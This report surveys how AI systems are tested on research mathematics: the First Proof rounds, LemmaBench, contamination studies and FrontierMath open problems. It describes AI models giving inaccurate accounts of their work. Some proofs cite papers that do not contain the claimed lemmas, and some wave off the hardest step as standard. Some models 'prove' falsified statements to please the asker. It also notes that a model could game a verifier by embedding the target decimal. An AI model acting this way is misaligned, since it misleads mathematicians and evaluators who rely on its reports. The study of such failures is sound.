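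- Question 3 asks for a random process with a given long-run distribution, and rules out processes defined from that distribution. The models used a standard recipe that does exactly this and works for any distribution.
- For question 7, the AI proofs relied on a false lemma linking a map's fixed points to a quantity called its Lefschetz number. Shmuel Weinberger refuted it with about the simplest map there is, which shifts every point of a line by the same distance. It has no fixed points, yet the quantity, as the proof defined it, is −1 rather than 0.

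The models came closer to a correct proof on Question 8. They found the right local argument but glued the pieces together incorrectly, and Abouzaid judged that one could repair the proof with a lot of calculation.

Anyone could also submit proofs during the week before the organizers released their own. OpenAI tried an unreleased model that was still in training, and believes that at least five of the model's ten proofs are probably correct. It had also counted question 2, but changed its mind after the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. OpenAI's researchers sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, asked it to expand some proofs after experts had commented, and in some cases picked the best of several attempts. The result is therefore closer to pass@k with expert selection than to pass@1.

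Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia produced two proofs for question 7, on which the organizers' own tests had failed. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) finds that one is valid and the other has a well-hidden fatal error. GPT-5.4, used as a checker, had difficulty pinpointing the error.

Scientific American reported that experts needed days to vet the submissions and soon doubted several that had looked credible. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, some proofs were nearly impossible to check, and it was often unclear how much of the work humans had done. The February round showed that AI could prove some unpublished lemmas, but its results could not be used to score any system reliably.

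### The second round

For the next round, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), the organizers ran the systems themselves. They gave four systems ten new problems, 24 hours and no human help. One system was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt. The others were harnesses from academic teams, which are programs that call a model many times, have it check its own work and assemble a final proof. Liam Price, the hobbyist who had worked on Erdős's problems with ChatGPT, was on the team behind one harness, ProofCouncil.

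The selection made the problems harder for AI than a random sample of research questions. In April the organizers tested several models on the candidate problems, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a limit of 30 minutes. None of these models solved any of the ten problems that the organizers then chose. They dropped one candidate because a model immediately reduced it to a published result, and another because a model searched and found a paper from which the answer followed quickly.

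Thirty specialists reviewed the proofs, mostly at a two-day meeting at Harvard, with two or three reviewing each proof. The review was double-blind, and the submissions carried names such as Ocelot and Badger. Referees chose one of four verdicts: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. The first two counted as a pass. A proof with an error needed only minor revisions if the referee judged that a specialist could fix it so reliably that nobody would need to check the correction.

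| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Princeton Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil has only nine verdicts because OpenAI server errors left it without an answer to problem 6. Technical faults also disrupted Momus, which used Gemini 3.1 Pro, so its single pass probably understates what it could do. The other two harnesses relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro.

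Of the 39 submissions, 17 passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing proof. People usually quote the second figure, but it combines the results of four systems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that it is not a 70% score for any of them. Nine of that survey's authors had worked on the UCLA system, which they disclose as a conflict of interest.

UCLA Moonshot cost about 40 times as much as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and received passing marks on the same five problems. ProofCouncil cost 27 times as much as ChatGPT and passed on two problems that ChatGPT had failed. One of these, problem 5, was to determine whether a certain randomly disturbed heat equation can settle into more than one long-run state. All three referees rated ProofCouncil's proof essentially flawless. It used a different argument from the authors' own and proved a stronger intermediate result.

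The amount of work a problem had taken people was a poor guide to how the systems would do on it. Several authors had recorded an estimate in advance:

| Problem | Human effort | Submissions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 7, topology | A few hours | 4 of 4 |
| 1, computability | Several days | 3 of 4 |
| 4, geometry | Two weeks, at a third of working time | 0 of 4 |
| 10, operator algebras | Two or three weeks for a strong graduate student | 0 of 4 |
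| 5, random equations | Four or five weeks | 1 of 4 |
| 6, lattices | Four or five months | 2 of 3 |

Two mathematicians spent months on problem 6, yet two systems wrote essentially flawless proofs of it. No system made substantial progress on problem 4, which had taken Larry Guth much less time. ChatGPT's proof of problem 4 relied on a theorem that it attributed to one of Guth's earlier papers. The paper does not contain that theorem, which was practically the statement ChatGPT had to prove.

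Problem 2 had the opposite difficulty, because the relevant paper did exist. Richard Schwartz had adapted the problem from his theorem on how short a paper Möbius band can be, and wrote beforehand that a correct solution unlike his own would leave him "wildly impressed". Three systems solved it, all by translating his published proof. ProofCouncil and UCLA Moonshot even kept the letters he uses as labels but did not cite the paper. A human submission that did this would probably have been rejected immediately. Both proofs still passed, because a correct, comprehensible proof could not be graded below "minor revisions", however bad its citations were.

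This rule makes sense for testing whether AI can produce a correct proof, but the number of passes overstates how many proofs a journal would accept. The rule also still requires some judgement. On problem 8, the referees debated whether ProofCouncil's proof needed major revisions or should be rejected. The proof depended on a claim that they thought was probably true, but that neither the proof nor the literature established.

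### One problem and a flawed proof

Problem 3, by Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, concerns several coins, each of which comes up heads with probability p. Each coin has a weight, and the weights add up to 1, so the total weight of the coins that land heads is p on average. The problem is to find the values of p for which this total is at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights are.

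Some values of p fail. If p = 0.6 and there are two coins of weight 1/2, both must come up heads, which has a probability of only 0.36. If p = 0.4 and there are three coins of weight 1/3, at least two must come up heads, which has a probability of only 0.352. The same two sets of coins rule out every p strictly between 1/3 and 1, except 1/2.

Other values of p also work. For p = 1/3, colour each weight red, green or blue at random. The three colour totals add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/3 or more. Each colour is equally likely to reach 1/3, and the three probabilities add up to at least 1, so each is at least 1/3. Each weight is red with probability 1/3, so the red total has the same distribution as the total weight of the heads. With k colours, the same argument proves the case p = 1/k, which includes the exception at 1/2 when k = 2.

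This leaves the other values of p below 1/3. They may all work, but Milojević and Sudakov thought proving this could be as hard as the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, which has been open for almost 40 years. The conjecture says that if n numbers have a sum of at least 0, and n is at least 4k, then a certain minimum number of the groups of k among them also have a sum of at least 0. This minimum is the number of groups that contain one particular number. Milojević and Sudakov's main idea was to connect the coin problem with this conjecture. A known partial result on the conjecture then gave them every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, so even the human solution left most of the range open.

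ChatGPT 5.5 Pro claimed to prove the whole range up to 1/3. Its proof had two main steps:

1. A comparison lemma reduces coins of unequal weight to coins of equal weight.
2. An estimate for equal coins completes the proof.

If both lemmas held, the rest of the argument would be correct, and the referees called it straightforward. But ChatGPT did not prove either lemma. It cited papers that do not contain them. A slightly weaker version of the first lemma would already yield a form of Csóka's conjecture, which is open and probably at least as hard as the original problem. Nearly all the difficulty therefore lay in a single lemma that the proof cited without proving. UCLA Moonshot tried the same plan, and the referees found a counterexample to its version of the comparison lemma. They rejected both proofs.

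ProofCouncil claimed much less. It ruled out values of p between 1/3 and 1 other than 1/2, and proved the inequality for p = 1/k and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. The result for 2/k appears to be new. ProofCouncil missed the connection with the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, but what it proved was correct, and all three referees recommended minor revisions. Momus proved only the 1/k cases and guessed that no other values work apart from 0. ProofCouncil's result for 2/7 disproves this.

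Grading only the final answers might well have reversed the ranking of these submissions, because ChatGPT gave the range that specialists suspect is right, while ProofCouncil gave an incomplete list.

Throughout the second round, referees repeatedly found that the AI proofs covered routine steps in great detail but the hardest step too briefly, either describing it as standard or citing a paper that did not support it. This makes the proofs slow to mark, because the careful parts give little sign of where the gap is.

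### October 2026

The third round penalised wrong answers, so that a system would do better by submitting nothing than by making referees read a bad proof. First Proof (2026) announced the results on October 14. ProofCouncil, now built mainly on GPT-6 Astra, solved nine of ten problems, while GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven. Every problem had a correct solution from at least one of the five systems.

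Humanize, the first entrant to use an open-weight model (Kimi K3, which anyone can download), solved none of the problems, and every proof it submitted had major errors. Reviewers generally found it less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, a model from December 2025. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) shows that Siege, Anthropic's harness running Claude Opus 5.5, left some problems unanswered. That may have been the right decision under the new rules.

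GPT-6 Astra's run cost $36, or about $5 per solved problem, and ProofCouncil's cost $1,888. First Proof counts both results as an improvement of two problems since June. Referees passed six of ProofCouncil's proofs, but First Proof's count also credits it with problem 6, on which the servers had failed.

The improvement is probably real, since the new problems allowed human proofs of up to 12 pages, compared with eight in June. Its size is less certain because the problems and the scoring both changed, and *From Solvers to Research* advises against pooling the two rounds. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) calls First Proof probably the most comprehensive picture available to research mathematicians, but considers it too new to extrapolate from.

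Correctness improved more than writing did. Reviewers found the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and in seven of ProofCouncil's. They also gave a third of ProofCouncil's solutions a negative average score for exposition.

### LemmaBench

*LemmaBench* (Peyronnet, Gloeckle and Hayat, 2026) collects lemmas from papers that mathematicians have just posted online. A language model adds the definitions and assumptions that each lemma needs, other models try to prove it, and a further model checks whether the proof is correct. Because models do the marking, LemmaBench can cover hundreds of lemmas and renew them as often as every week, whereas First Proof needs about thirty specialists to mark ten problems.

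One of their examples of a self-contained lemma is that if a and c are positive, u ≥ 1, and au ≤ b + c log u, then u is at most the larger of e^(b/c) and 4c²/a². The proof is short. If u > e^(b/c), then b < c log u, so au < 2c log u. But log u is always less than √u, so au < 2c√u, and therefore u < 4c²/a². Many lemmas are harder, but much of research consists of such steps, and First Proof's selection would have excluded them.

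In September 2025 the best model, GPT-5, proved 12.3% of the lemmas at the first attempt. It reached 29.6% on a new set in February 2026, and GPT-5.5 reached 40.8% on lemmas from late April. These figures depend heavily on the marker. For the April set, Peyronnet and colleagues had three models mark one another's proofs as well as their own:

| Model writing the proofs | Marked by GPT-5.5 | Marked by Gemini 3.1 | Marked by DeepSeek-R1 |
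|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 40.8% | 65.8% | 51.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 30.8% | 69.2% | 44.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.3% | 51.8% | 40.9% |

GPT-5.5 accepted 49 of its own 120 proofs (40.8%), while Gemini accepted 79 of the same 120. The choice of marker also changes which model ranks first. GPT-5.5 was the strictest marker, which makes the 40.8% more credible than the other figures, but it was marking its own work.

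Mathematicians checked 44 proofs, all from the September 2025 set. They agreed with 67% to 83% of the proofs that a model had accepted, depending on the model. If the top rate still applied in April, GPT-5.5's score would fall to about 34%. That correction covers only wrongly accepted proofs, and nobody has measured how many correct proofs the markers rejected. Peyronnet and colleagues expect newer models to mark proofs at least as reliably as older ones, which is plausible but untested.

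First Proof also ran GPT-5.5 in its preliminary tests that same April, and the model solved none of the ten problems that made up the second round. The gap between this result and its 40.8% on LemmaBench comes largely from how each test chose its problems. LemmaBench samples steps from mathematicians' papers, including routine ones, while First Proof kept only problems that the models it tried had failed to solve.

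## Experiments that separate recall from reasoning

First Proof and LemmaBench use new problems so that models cannot have trained on the solutions. Other researchers have tried to measure how much this precaution matters. They hypothesize that a model scores well on a published test because its training data included the problems or near copies of them. If so, its score should fall when the problems change.

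Researchers have tested whether models recall or reason by writing new problems that match old ones, changing the numbers or conditions in old problems, and using problems from contests held after a model's training data ends. A lower score on these problems can be a sign of recall, but scores also fall when problems get harder, so much of the disagreement over these experiments is about whether the difficulty stayed the same.

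### Fresh problems that match old ones

The best-known early experiment compared models' accuracy on GSM8K, OpenAI's set of about 8,500 school word problems, with their accuracy on new problems of the same kind. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) used a newly commissioned set, GSM1k, that matched GSM8K in style and level. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on GSM1k, and in several model families, models of nearly every size did worse.

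The researchers also measured how likely each model was to generate the GSM8K problems. The more likely a model was to generate them, the more its score tended to drop on the new problems (a rank correlation of about 0.6). This is better evidence of recall than the drop alone, because if the new problems were simply harder, there would be no obvious reason for these models' scores to drop the most.

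An invented example shows how one might get from a gap to an amount of recall. Suppose that a model scores 90% on public problems and 78% on fresh ones that match them. Let m be the share of public problems that the model recalls. If it always gets those right, and gets the others right as often as it does fresh ones, then

0.90 = m + (1 − m) × 0.78

and m is 0.12/0.22, or about 55%. This is much larger than the 12-point gap because the model would have solved most of the recalled problems anyway. The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If half of the gap arose because the fresh problems were harder, the share would be 38%.

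The gap could also be noise. With 30 fresh problems, the standard error of the 78% is √(0.78 × 0.22/30), or about 7.6 points, so the model's true rate on such problems could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 93%. Many contests have 30 problems or fewer. With 300 problems, the standard error would be 2.4 points, and the recalled share would probably lie between 42% and 63%. GSM1k has about 1,000 problems, so chance can't explain its largest drops.

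### Changed numbers and changed conditions

Altering old problems takes less work than writing new ones. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains that when a small edit changes the meaning of a question, a model that relies on memory will tend to give the old answer, while a model that reasons should change its answer.

In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues turned GSM8K problems into templates, called GSM-Symbolic, in which a program can replace the names and numbers. Their results suggested that some models had trained on GSM8K. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar test with new numbers. Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, made logical errors 6 percentage points more often on the altered problems, Mistral 7B 4 points more often, and GPT-4o about 1 point more often. Two other small models made them 2 points less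 often, which recall cannot explain, so a gap of 1 or 2 points is weak evidence of recall.

By 2026, researchers had little left to find with grade-school problems. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) reports a test of Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, on 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems. When the model reasoned in writing, its accuracy fell by 1.3 points.

Changing the numbers usually leaves the method intact. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, wanted to know what happens when the old method no longer works. Twelve doctoral students took 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, the set of high-school competition problems, and altered each one twice. The simple change kept the method, while the hard change made it fail with as few edits as possible. This is one of the hard changes:

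| | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Ten people sit at a round table. Three of them, chosen at random, give a presentation. How likely is it that the three sit in consecutive seats? | The three now present in a specific order. How likely is it that the first sits next to the second, and the second next to the third? |
| Correct answer | 1/12 | 1/36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet's wrong answer | | 1/12 |

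There are 120 ways to choose three people, and ten of them are blocks of neighbours, which gives a probability of 1/12. The altered question also requires the second presenter to be in the middle of the block. That happens in a third of those cases, which gives 1/36. Claude correctly noted that the three had to sit together, but then solved the original problem.

The example is not conclusive evidence of memorisation. Claude answered correctly in half of 20 attempts, and only about three of its ten wrong answers came from this mistake. A student who had never seen the original could also overlook the condition about the middle seat. Huang and colleagues found almost no cases of a model repeating its solution to the original word for word. In a sample of 20 errors, they attributed 40% of o1-mini's mistakes and 25% of Claude's to memorisation, mostly meaning that the model used a familiar method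 without checking that it still applied.

They also put the original problem and its solution in the prompt. This helped the larger models with some of the hard changes but made them fail others they had previously solved, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. A solution to a similar problem in the prompt can therefore mislead a model, which makes it more plausible that one from the training data can too.

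Their scores for five of the 18 models were:

| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.1% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

MetaMath, a small model built for mathematics, is the clearest case of recall. The MATH benchmark has one part for training models and another for testing them. MetaMath solved 32% of the original problems from the training part but only 5% of those from the test part. After the simple change, it solved 7% of the training problems and 8% of the test problems.

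The two reasoning models at the top of the table lost almost no points on the simple changes and about 15 points on the hard ones. The hard problems require harder mathematics by design, so it is impossible to tell how much of that loss comes from memory. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) points out that even changing the numbers alters the mathematical problem. Its tests scramble the text of a problem and include instructions for decoding it, which leaves the mathematics unchanged.

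### Putnam problems, renamed and rewritten

Testing whether recall explains success at undergraduate level requires problems at that level. One source is the William Lowell Putnam Competition, an annual contest for North American undergraduates. *Putnam-AXIOM* (Gulati, Miranda and colleagues, 2025) contains 522 Putnam problems, along with programs that generate variants of 100 of them. One problem from 2011 is to count the points of a grid that cannot be the end of a certain kind of spiral. The answer is 10,053 in the original, where the coordinates run from 0 to 2011, and 23,398 in a variant where they run to 4680.

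Both answers equal 5N − 2, where N is the largest coordinate. A model that had memorized the worked solution would only need to substitute the new N. In 63 of the 100 variants, only the variable names change, and the answer stays the same.

All the models did worse on the variants. OpenAI's o1-preview, the strongest of them, solved 42% of the full set, but the size of its drop is unclear. It lost 19.6 points, almost half its score, according to the abstract, but 17%, apparently as a share of its score, according to the results section.

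Gulati and colleagues ran a more informative experiment in which they contaminated a model on purpose. Before the extra training, it solved 23% of the originals and 12% of the variants. Afterwards it solved 80% and 33%. The formula above gives a recalled share of 70% for the later scores, which is a sensible answer for a model known to be contaminated. The model also improved by 21 points on the variants, so what it had stored helped it solve some of them, and a test with variants will miss that part of the benefit.

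Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025) did this on a larger scale in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*. They took all 1,051 Putnam problems from 1938 to 2024, most of which require a proof, and made five versions of each. Four only rename the variables, for example to unrelated words, misleading words or strings of random letters. The fifth changes the setting and the answer but keeps the plan of the solution. Language models wrote the fifth version and marked the solutions, and people checked samples.

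| Model | Original | Worst renaming | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4% | 72.8% | 63.5% |
| Grok 4 | 60.1% | 55.2% | 45.5% |
| o3 | 51.5% | 46.8% | 38.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.5% | 21.4% | 13.8% |

Renaming lowered these models' scores by about five points at most, so they were not just matching the wording of old problems. The rewrites lowered their scores by 13 to 15 points. Hao and colleagues conclude that the models' main weakness is carrying a plan over to a new setting. As evidence, they report that giving a model the opening of an expert's solution helped it with renamed problems but made no significant difference on the rewrites.

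However, many of the rewrites are harder than the originals. A 1938 problem asks for the proportions of a buoy, made of a cylinder and two cones, that holds the most for a given surface area. The best ratio of height to radius is 2√5/5. In the rewrite the buoy has only one cone, and the best ratio x is the solution of

15x³ − 32x² + 96x − 128 = 0,

which is about 1.552. The plan is the same, but the algebra is much worse.

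To check whether the rewrites were harder, Hao and colleagues had another model compare the difficulty of each pair without being told which problem was the original. It rated 487 of the rewrites harder, 27 easier and 537 about the same. On those 537, average accuracy fell by only 3.4 points, from 21.5% to 18.1%, compared with about 10 points on the full set. By the formula above, the models would have recalled about 4% of these problems. The drop in points somewhat understates the decline, because the models also scored lower on these originals. Relative to their scores on the originals, they lost 16% here and 35% on the full set. Still, differences in difficulty probably account for much of the drop on the full set.

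Hao and colleagues also found the gap in a newer open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from April 2026. They tested it on a sample of 100 problems. Among the 76 pairs with usable answers, it solved 57% of the originals and 33% of the rewrites. They did not repeat the difficulty check for this sample, so the 24-point drop has the same two possible explanations.

### Contests held after training

Testing models on a new contest avoids the problem of judging whether an alteration made a question harder. MathArena, a project of ETH Zurich and the Sofia institute INSAIT, runs models on contests within hours or days of the event. The project's first report, *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME, a qualifying exam for the US olympiad. The 2024 problems had been online long enough to enter training data.

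Contests vary in difficulty from year to year, so the paper adjusts for this using human results. It matches each 2025 score to the equivalent 2024 score among human contestants, then checks whether the models' scores follow the same pattern. Many models scored 10% to 20% higher on the 2024 exam than the human results predicted, and one, QwQ-Preview-32B, scored about 40% higher. The excess was much smaller for the Harvard–MIT tournament, which is less well known and so less likely to be in training data.

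Problems in a new contest may already have appeared online in a similar form. Balunovic and colleagues found this for eight of the 30 AIME problems from 2025, most of them easy, and for one of the 30 problems from the tournament.

More recent high scores are hard to explain by recall of particular problems. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a MathArena report from May, covers the USA Mathematical Olympiad. The best model available before the 2025 contest scored just under 5% on that year's problems, while on the 2026 problems GPT-5.4 scored 95% and GPT-5.5 scored 98%. GPT-5.5 came out in April, a month after the contest, so GPT-5.4's score is probably less affected by exposure to the problems. Both years' problems were new when the contests took place, so stored solutions to old problems cannot account for a rise of 90 points.

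MathArena entered solutions written by language models in the December 2025 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, and the official graders marked them. A DeepSeek model running in a harness scored 86%, which would have placed it among the top three human contestants. No model that Hao and colleagues tested did as well on old Putnam problems, where recall could have helped. The comparison is rough because of the harness and the different markers, but the score on an unseen exam shows that a system can do well on undergraduate problems without leaked solutions.

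MathArena also tests models on material from new research papers. GPT-5.5 correctly answered 74% of 103 questions taken from the abstracts of papers that appeared between January and April 2026, without web access. For another test, the project altered 87 statements from recent abstracts to make them false and asked models to prove them. A response passed if it identified the problem or acknowledged having no proof. GPT-5.5 passed 72% of the time, GPT-5.4 38%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 16% and Claude Opus 4.6 less than 5%. Failed responses usually treated the false statement as true and offered a proof.

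This resembles the round-table mistake, in which a model overlooks the condition that makes the question different. But these papers were only weeks or months old, so most of the models are very unlikely to have memorized the original theorems. An answer that ignores a changed condition may come from recall, or just from the model's tendency to give users what they ask for.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

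In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple noted that models did worse on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, although people had done better. This suggested contamination, but the group also wanted problems whose difficulty they could control, so they replaced contest problems with four puzzles that can be made larger one step at a time.

One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In another, River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

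Reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. Near that size they also began to write less, although they were well under their length limit. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not help. Claude almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but it failed a River Crossing puzzle with three pairs that takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had probably seen few of them in training. They concluded that the models lacked a general ability to solve problems.

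Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that he wrote largely with Claude Opus, objected on three grounds:

- Long solutions may not fit. At about ten tokens (fragments of text) per move, a model limited to 64,000 tokens runs out of room at 13 disks, and models sometimes wrote that they were stopping to save space.
- River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people. Shojaee and colleagues had included such puzzles and counted every answer as a failure.
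- When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, instead of a list of moves, they nearly always succeeded. He had run only a few trials.

The objection about River Crossing was correct, and the revised version of the Apple paper leaves out those puzzles, along with the Tower of Hanoi above 12 disks. The objection about length is weaker, because the models began to fail at seven or eight disks, where the full list of moves takes about 2,500 tokens. With eight disks, the first illegal move came after about 40 of the 255 moves. The program is also poor evidence of reasoning, since the algorithm is in many textbooks and a model could write it from memory.

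Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time to rule out the length of the answer as the obstacle, but the model still failed at around eight disks. On River Crossing puzzles that have a solution, it succeeded with 100 pairs and a boat for four people. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, puzzles which have few solutions, so the number of pairs was a bad measure of difficulty.

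The Apple group had found a real but narrow weakness in the models of mid-2025. Moving eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi takes 255 careful steps but no new idea, and most people would make a mistake somewhere too. A month later, language models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which mainly rewards finding new ideas rather than carrying out a long routine without error.

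### What a small gap can hide

If a model does much worse on fresh problems than on old ones of the same difficulty, and there are enough problems to rule out chance, its old score was inflated. A small gap is harder to interpret. Balunovic and colleagues observe that altered problems still require the same patterns of reasoning as the originals, and the spiral problem shows that a model may need to add little to a stored solution. New contest problems only partly avoid this difficulty, because their authors write for contestants who have spent years practising on past papers.

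None of these experiments can distinguish a model that chooses sensibly among known methods from one that devises its own, because known methods can solve nearly all the problems. A problem that specialists have tried and failed to solve is more likely to need a new method.

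## Fixed sets of open problems

An open problem has no finished solution for a model to copy, unless mathematicians have overlooked an old one, as they had with Erdős's problem 333. A model's answer can still overlap with the literature. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) treats this overlap as a matter of degree, since a new combination of known results can be legitimate research.

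A list of solved open problems does not show how often models succeed, because it omits the number of problems attempted. If one company solves ten of the 20 problems it tries and another solves ten of 1,000, their success rates are 50% and 1%, but both announce ten solutions.

### What the announcements leave out

Terence Tao took up this point in a public lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, writes the claim that AI can do research mathematics as a template: some tools, at some expense and with some human supervision, can do some research tasks with some rate of success. Each "some" is a blank, and people who disagree about AI may simply have filled in the blanks differently. Most of the public evidence does little to fill them, because nobody gathered it under controlled conditions. Tao has four main criticisms:

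- People announce successes but not failures.
- They often do not disclose how many attempts they made or how much computing they used.
- They often do not say how much humans helped.
- They often leave it unclear how much of the solution was already in the literature.

In January, a new database of AI attempts at Erdős's problems showed a success rate of only 1% to 2%, with most successes on the easier problems (The Decoder, *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*, 2026). When OpenAI announced ten major results in August, its researcher Noam Brown added that the company had tried other major problems without success, but he didn't say how many (quoted in thezvi, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). A figure is available for the company's October release, for which thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) puts the number of problems attempted at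 about 4,000.

Adamczewski and Bloom add a fifth criticism, that nobody systematically tries different models on the same problems. When a new model solves a famous problem, older models may be able to solve it too, though people who hear the news will probably assume they could not. OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture with an unreleased model, but The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* reports that a mathematician got ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was already on sale, to reproduce the disproof. Such a rerun is not a fair comparison, because whoever writes the second prompt knows that the problem is within reach and may know that the conjecture is false.

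The remedy is to choose the problems in advance, test every model under the same conditions, and report every result. Epoch AI has built two sets of open problems for this purpose, which differ mainly in how the answers are checked.

### FrontierMath: Open Problems

The first set started in early 2026 as a pilot with 14 problems and had grown to 50 by the end of July. Working mathematicians proposed the problems. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), one of the set's purposes is to supply something of a denominator for AI's contributions to mathematics.

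Nobody has an answer key for an unsolved problem, so Epoch accepts only problems for which a program, called a verifier, can check a proposed solution. In the Hadamard problem, for example, a solution is hard to find but easy to check. A Hadamard matrix of order 668 has 446,224 entries, each of them 1 or −1. The number of ways to fill them in has more than 134,000 digits, so a computer can't search through them all. But it can check one matrix in seconds by confirming that each of the 222,778 pairs of rows agrees in exactly 334 places.

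Other problems require a construction that works for every whole number. No program can check infinitely many cases, so the model has to submit an algorithm. As Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* explains, the verifier then runs the algorithm on large numbers for which nobody knows a construction. Passing this check is strong evidence, but not proof, that the algorithm works in general.

HorizonMath, a set of 101 open problems from another group, has the same limitation. Some of its problems ask for an exact formula for a number that mathematicians know only as a decimal. For these, HorizonMath accepts a formula that matches the decimal to high precision. A close match can be a coincidence. For example, e^(π√163) is within a trillionth of a whole number but is not one. Requiring more matching digits makes such a coincidence very unlikely. A model could also cheat by writing the decimal into its formula,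 and Adamczewski and Bloom report that HorizonMath uses a language model to screen answers for this.

Epoch's editorial board, made up of Thomas Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik, reviews how much each solution would matter. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* defines four tiers:

| Tier | Standard |
|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | Somebody posed the problem at least ten years ago, and at least two independent teams have worked on it |
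| Solid result | A strong researcher in the area would be happy if this were their typical result |
| Major advance | A typical mathematician in a broad field such as number theory would take notice |
| Breakthrough | The solution would be a candidate for one of the year's best results in all of mathematics |

Some of the problems probably have no solution that a verifier could accept. If a problem asks for an object with certain properties, the verifier can check a proposed object but cannot accept a proof that none exists. The object might also exist but be too large to check. Epoch estimates, from very rough guesses about each problem, that 10% to 40% of the set is unsolvable as posed. A perfect system would therefore solve between 30 and 45 of 50 problems. Nobody knows which problems are unsolvable, so a model's failure on any single one means little. First Proof avoids this difficulty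 because its contributors have already proved their results.

Epoch gives each model four runs per problem, with web search and up to one million output tokens per run. It does not publish percentage scores because it retires each problem once somebody solves it, so later models face a different set. In June, it also stopped showing failed AI attempts on its website, according to its change log (Epoch AI, 2026). Outsiders can see how many problems there are, but no longer how often models have tried and failed, which was Tao's first criticism.

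### The Ramsey, Hadamard and M23 problems

The first solution came in March 2026, when Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, who had worked together on Erdős's problems, got one from GPT-5.4 Pro. Will Brian had contributed the problem, a conjecture from his 2019 paper with Paul Larson that the two had tried several times to prove without success. AI Beat's *when an ai writes the math paper* (2026) describes the task as finding large hypergraphs, networks whose links can join more than two points, that avoid a certain kind of partition. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that models from three companies, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, could then also solve it at least some of the time in Epoch's own setup.

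Brian planned to publish the solution, and the problem was in the lowest tier, but Epoch removed it on July 31 after deciding that it had never been notable enough. A conjecture from 2019 would fail the ten-year condition. In March, Epoch had dropped another problem with an AI-generated solution because it no longer thought any solution would be publishable. Both decisions may be right, but a solved problem probably gets more scrutiny than an unsolved one. If equally minor problems stay in the set because nobody has solved them, AI's record will look worse than it should.

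In August, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted a Hadamard matrix of order 668 on X, crediting two collaborators and Claude. He also announced matrices for every other missing order up to 2000. In *New Hadamard matrices*, Nechita (2026) describes checking the order-668 matrix on a phone with a short Python program that an AI wrote. The post did not explain how the team found the matrix. Nechita guesses that they combined new ideas, a strong model and a lot of computing in a loop that kept improving near misses.

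When Epoch launched the set, it warned that a company might solve a problem through a huge computer search, with less mathematical insight than expected. The matrix is correct, but it gives little indication of how much of the work was search. On August 12, Epoch marked the problem as solved by AI and said it would revise this if humans turned out to have contributed significantly to the main ideas.

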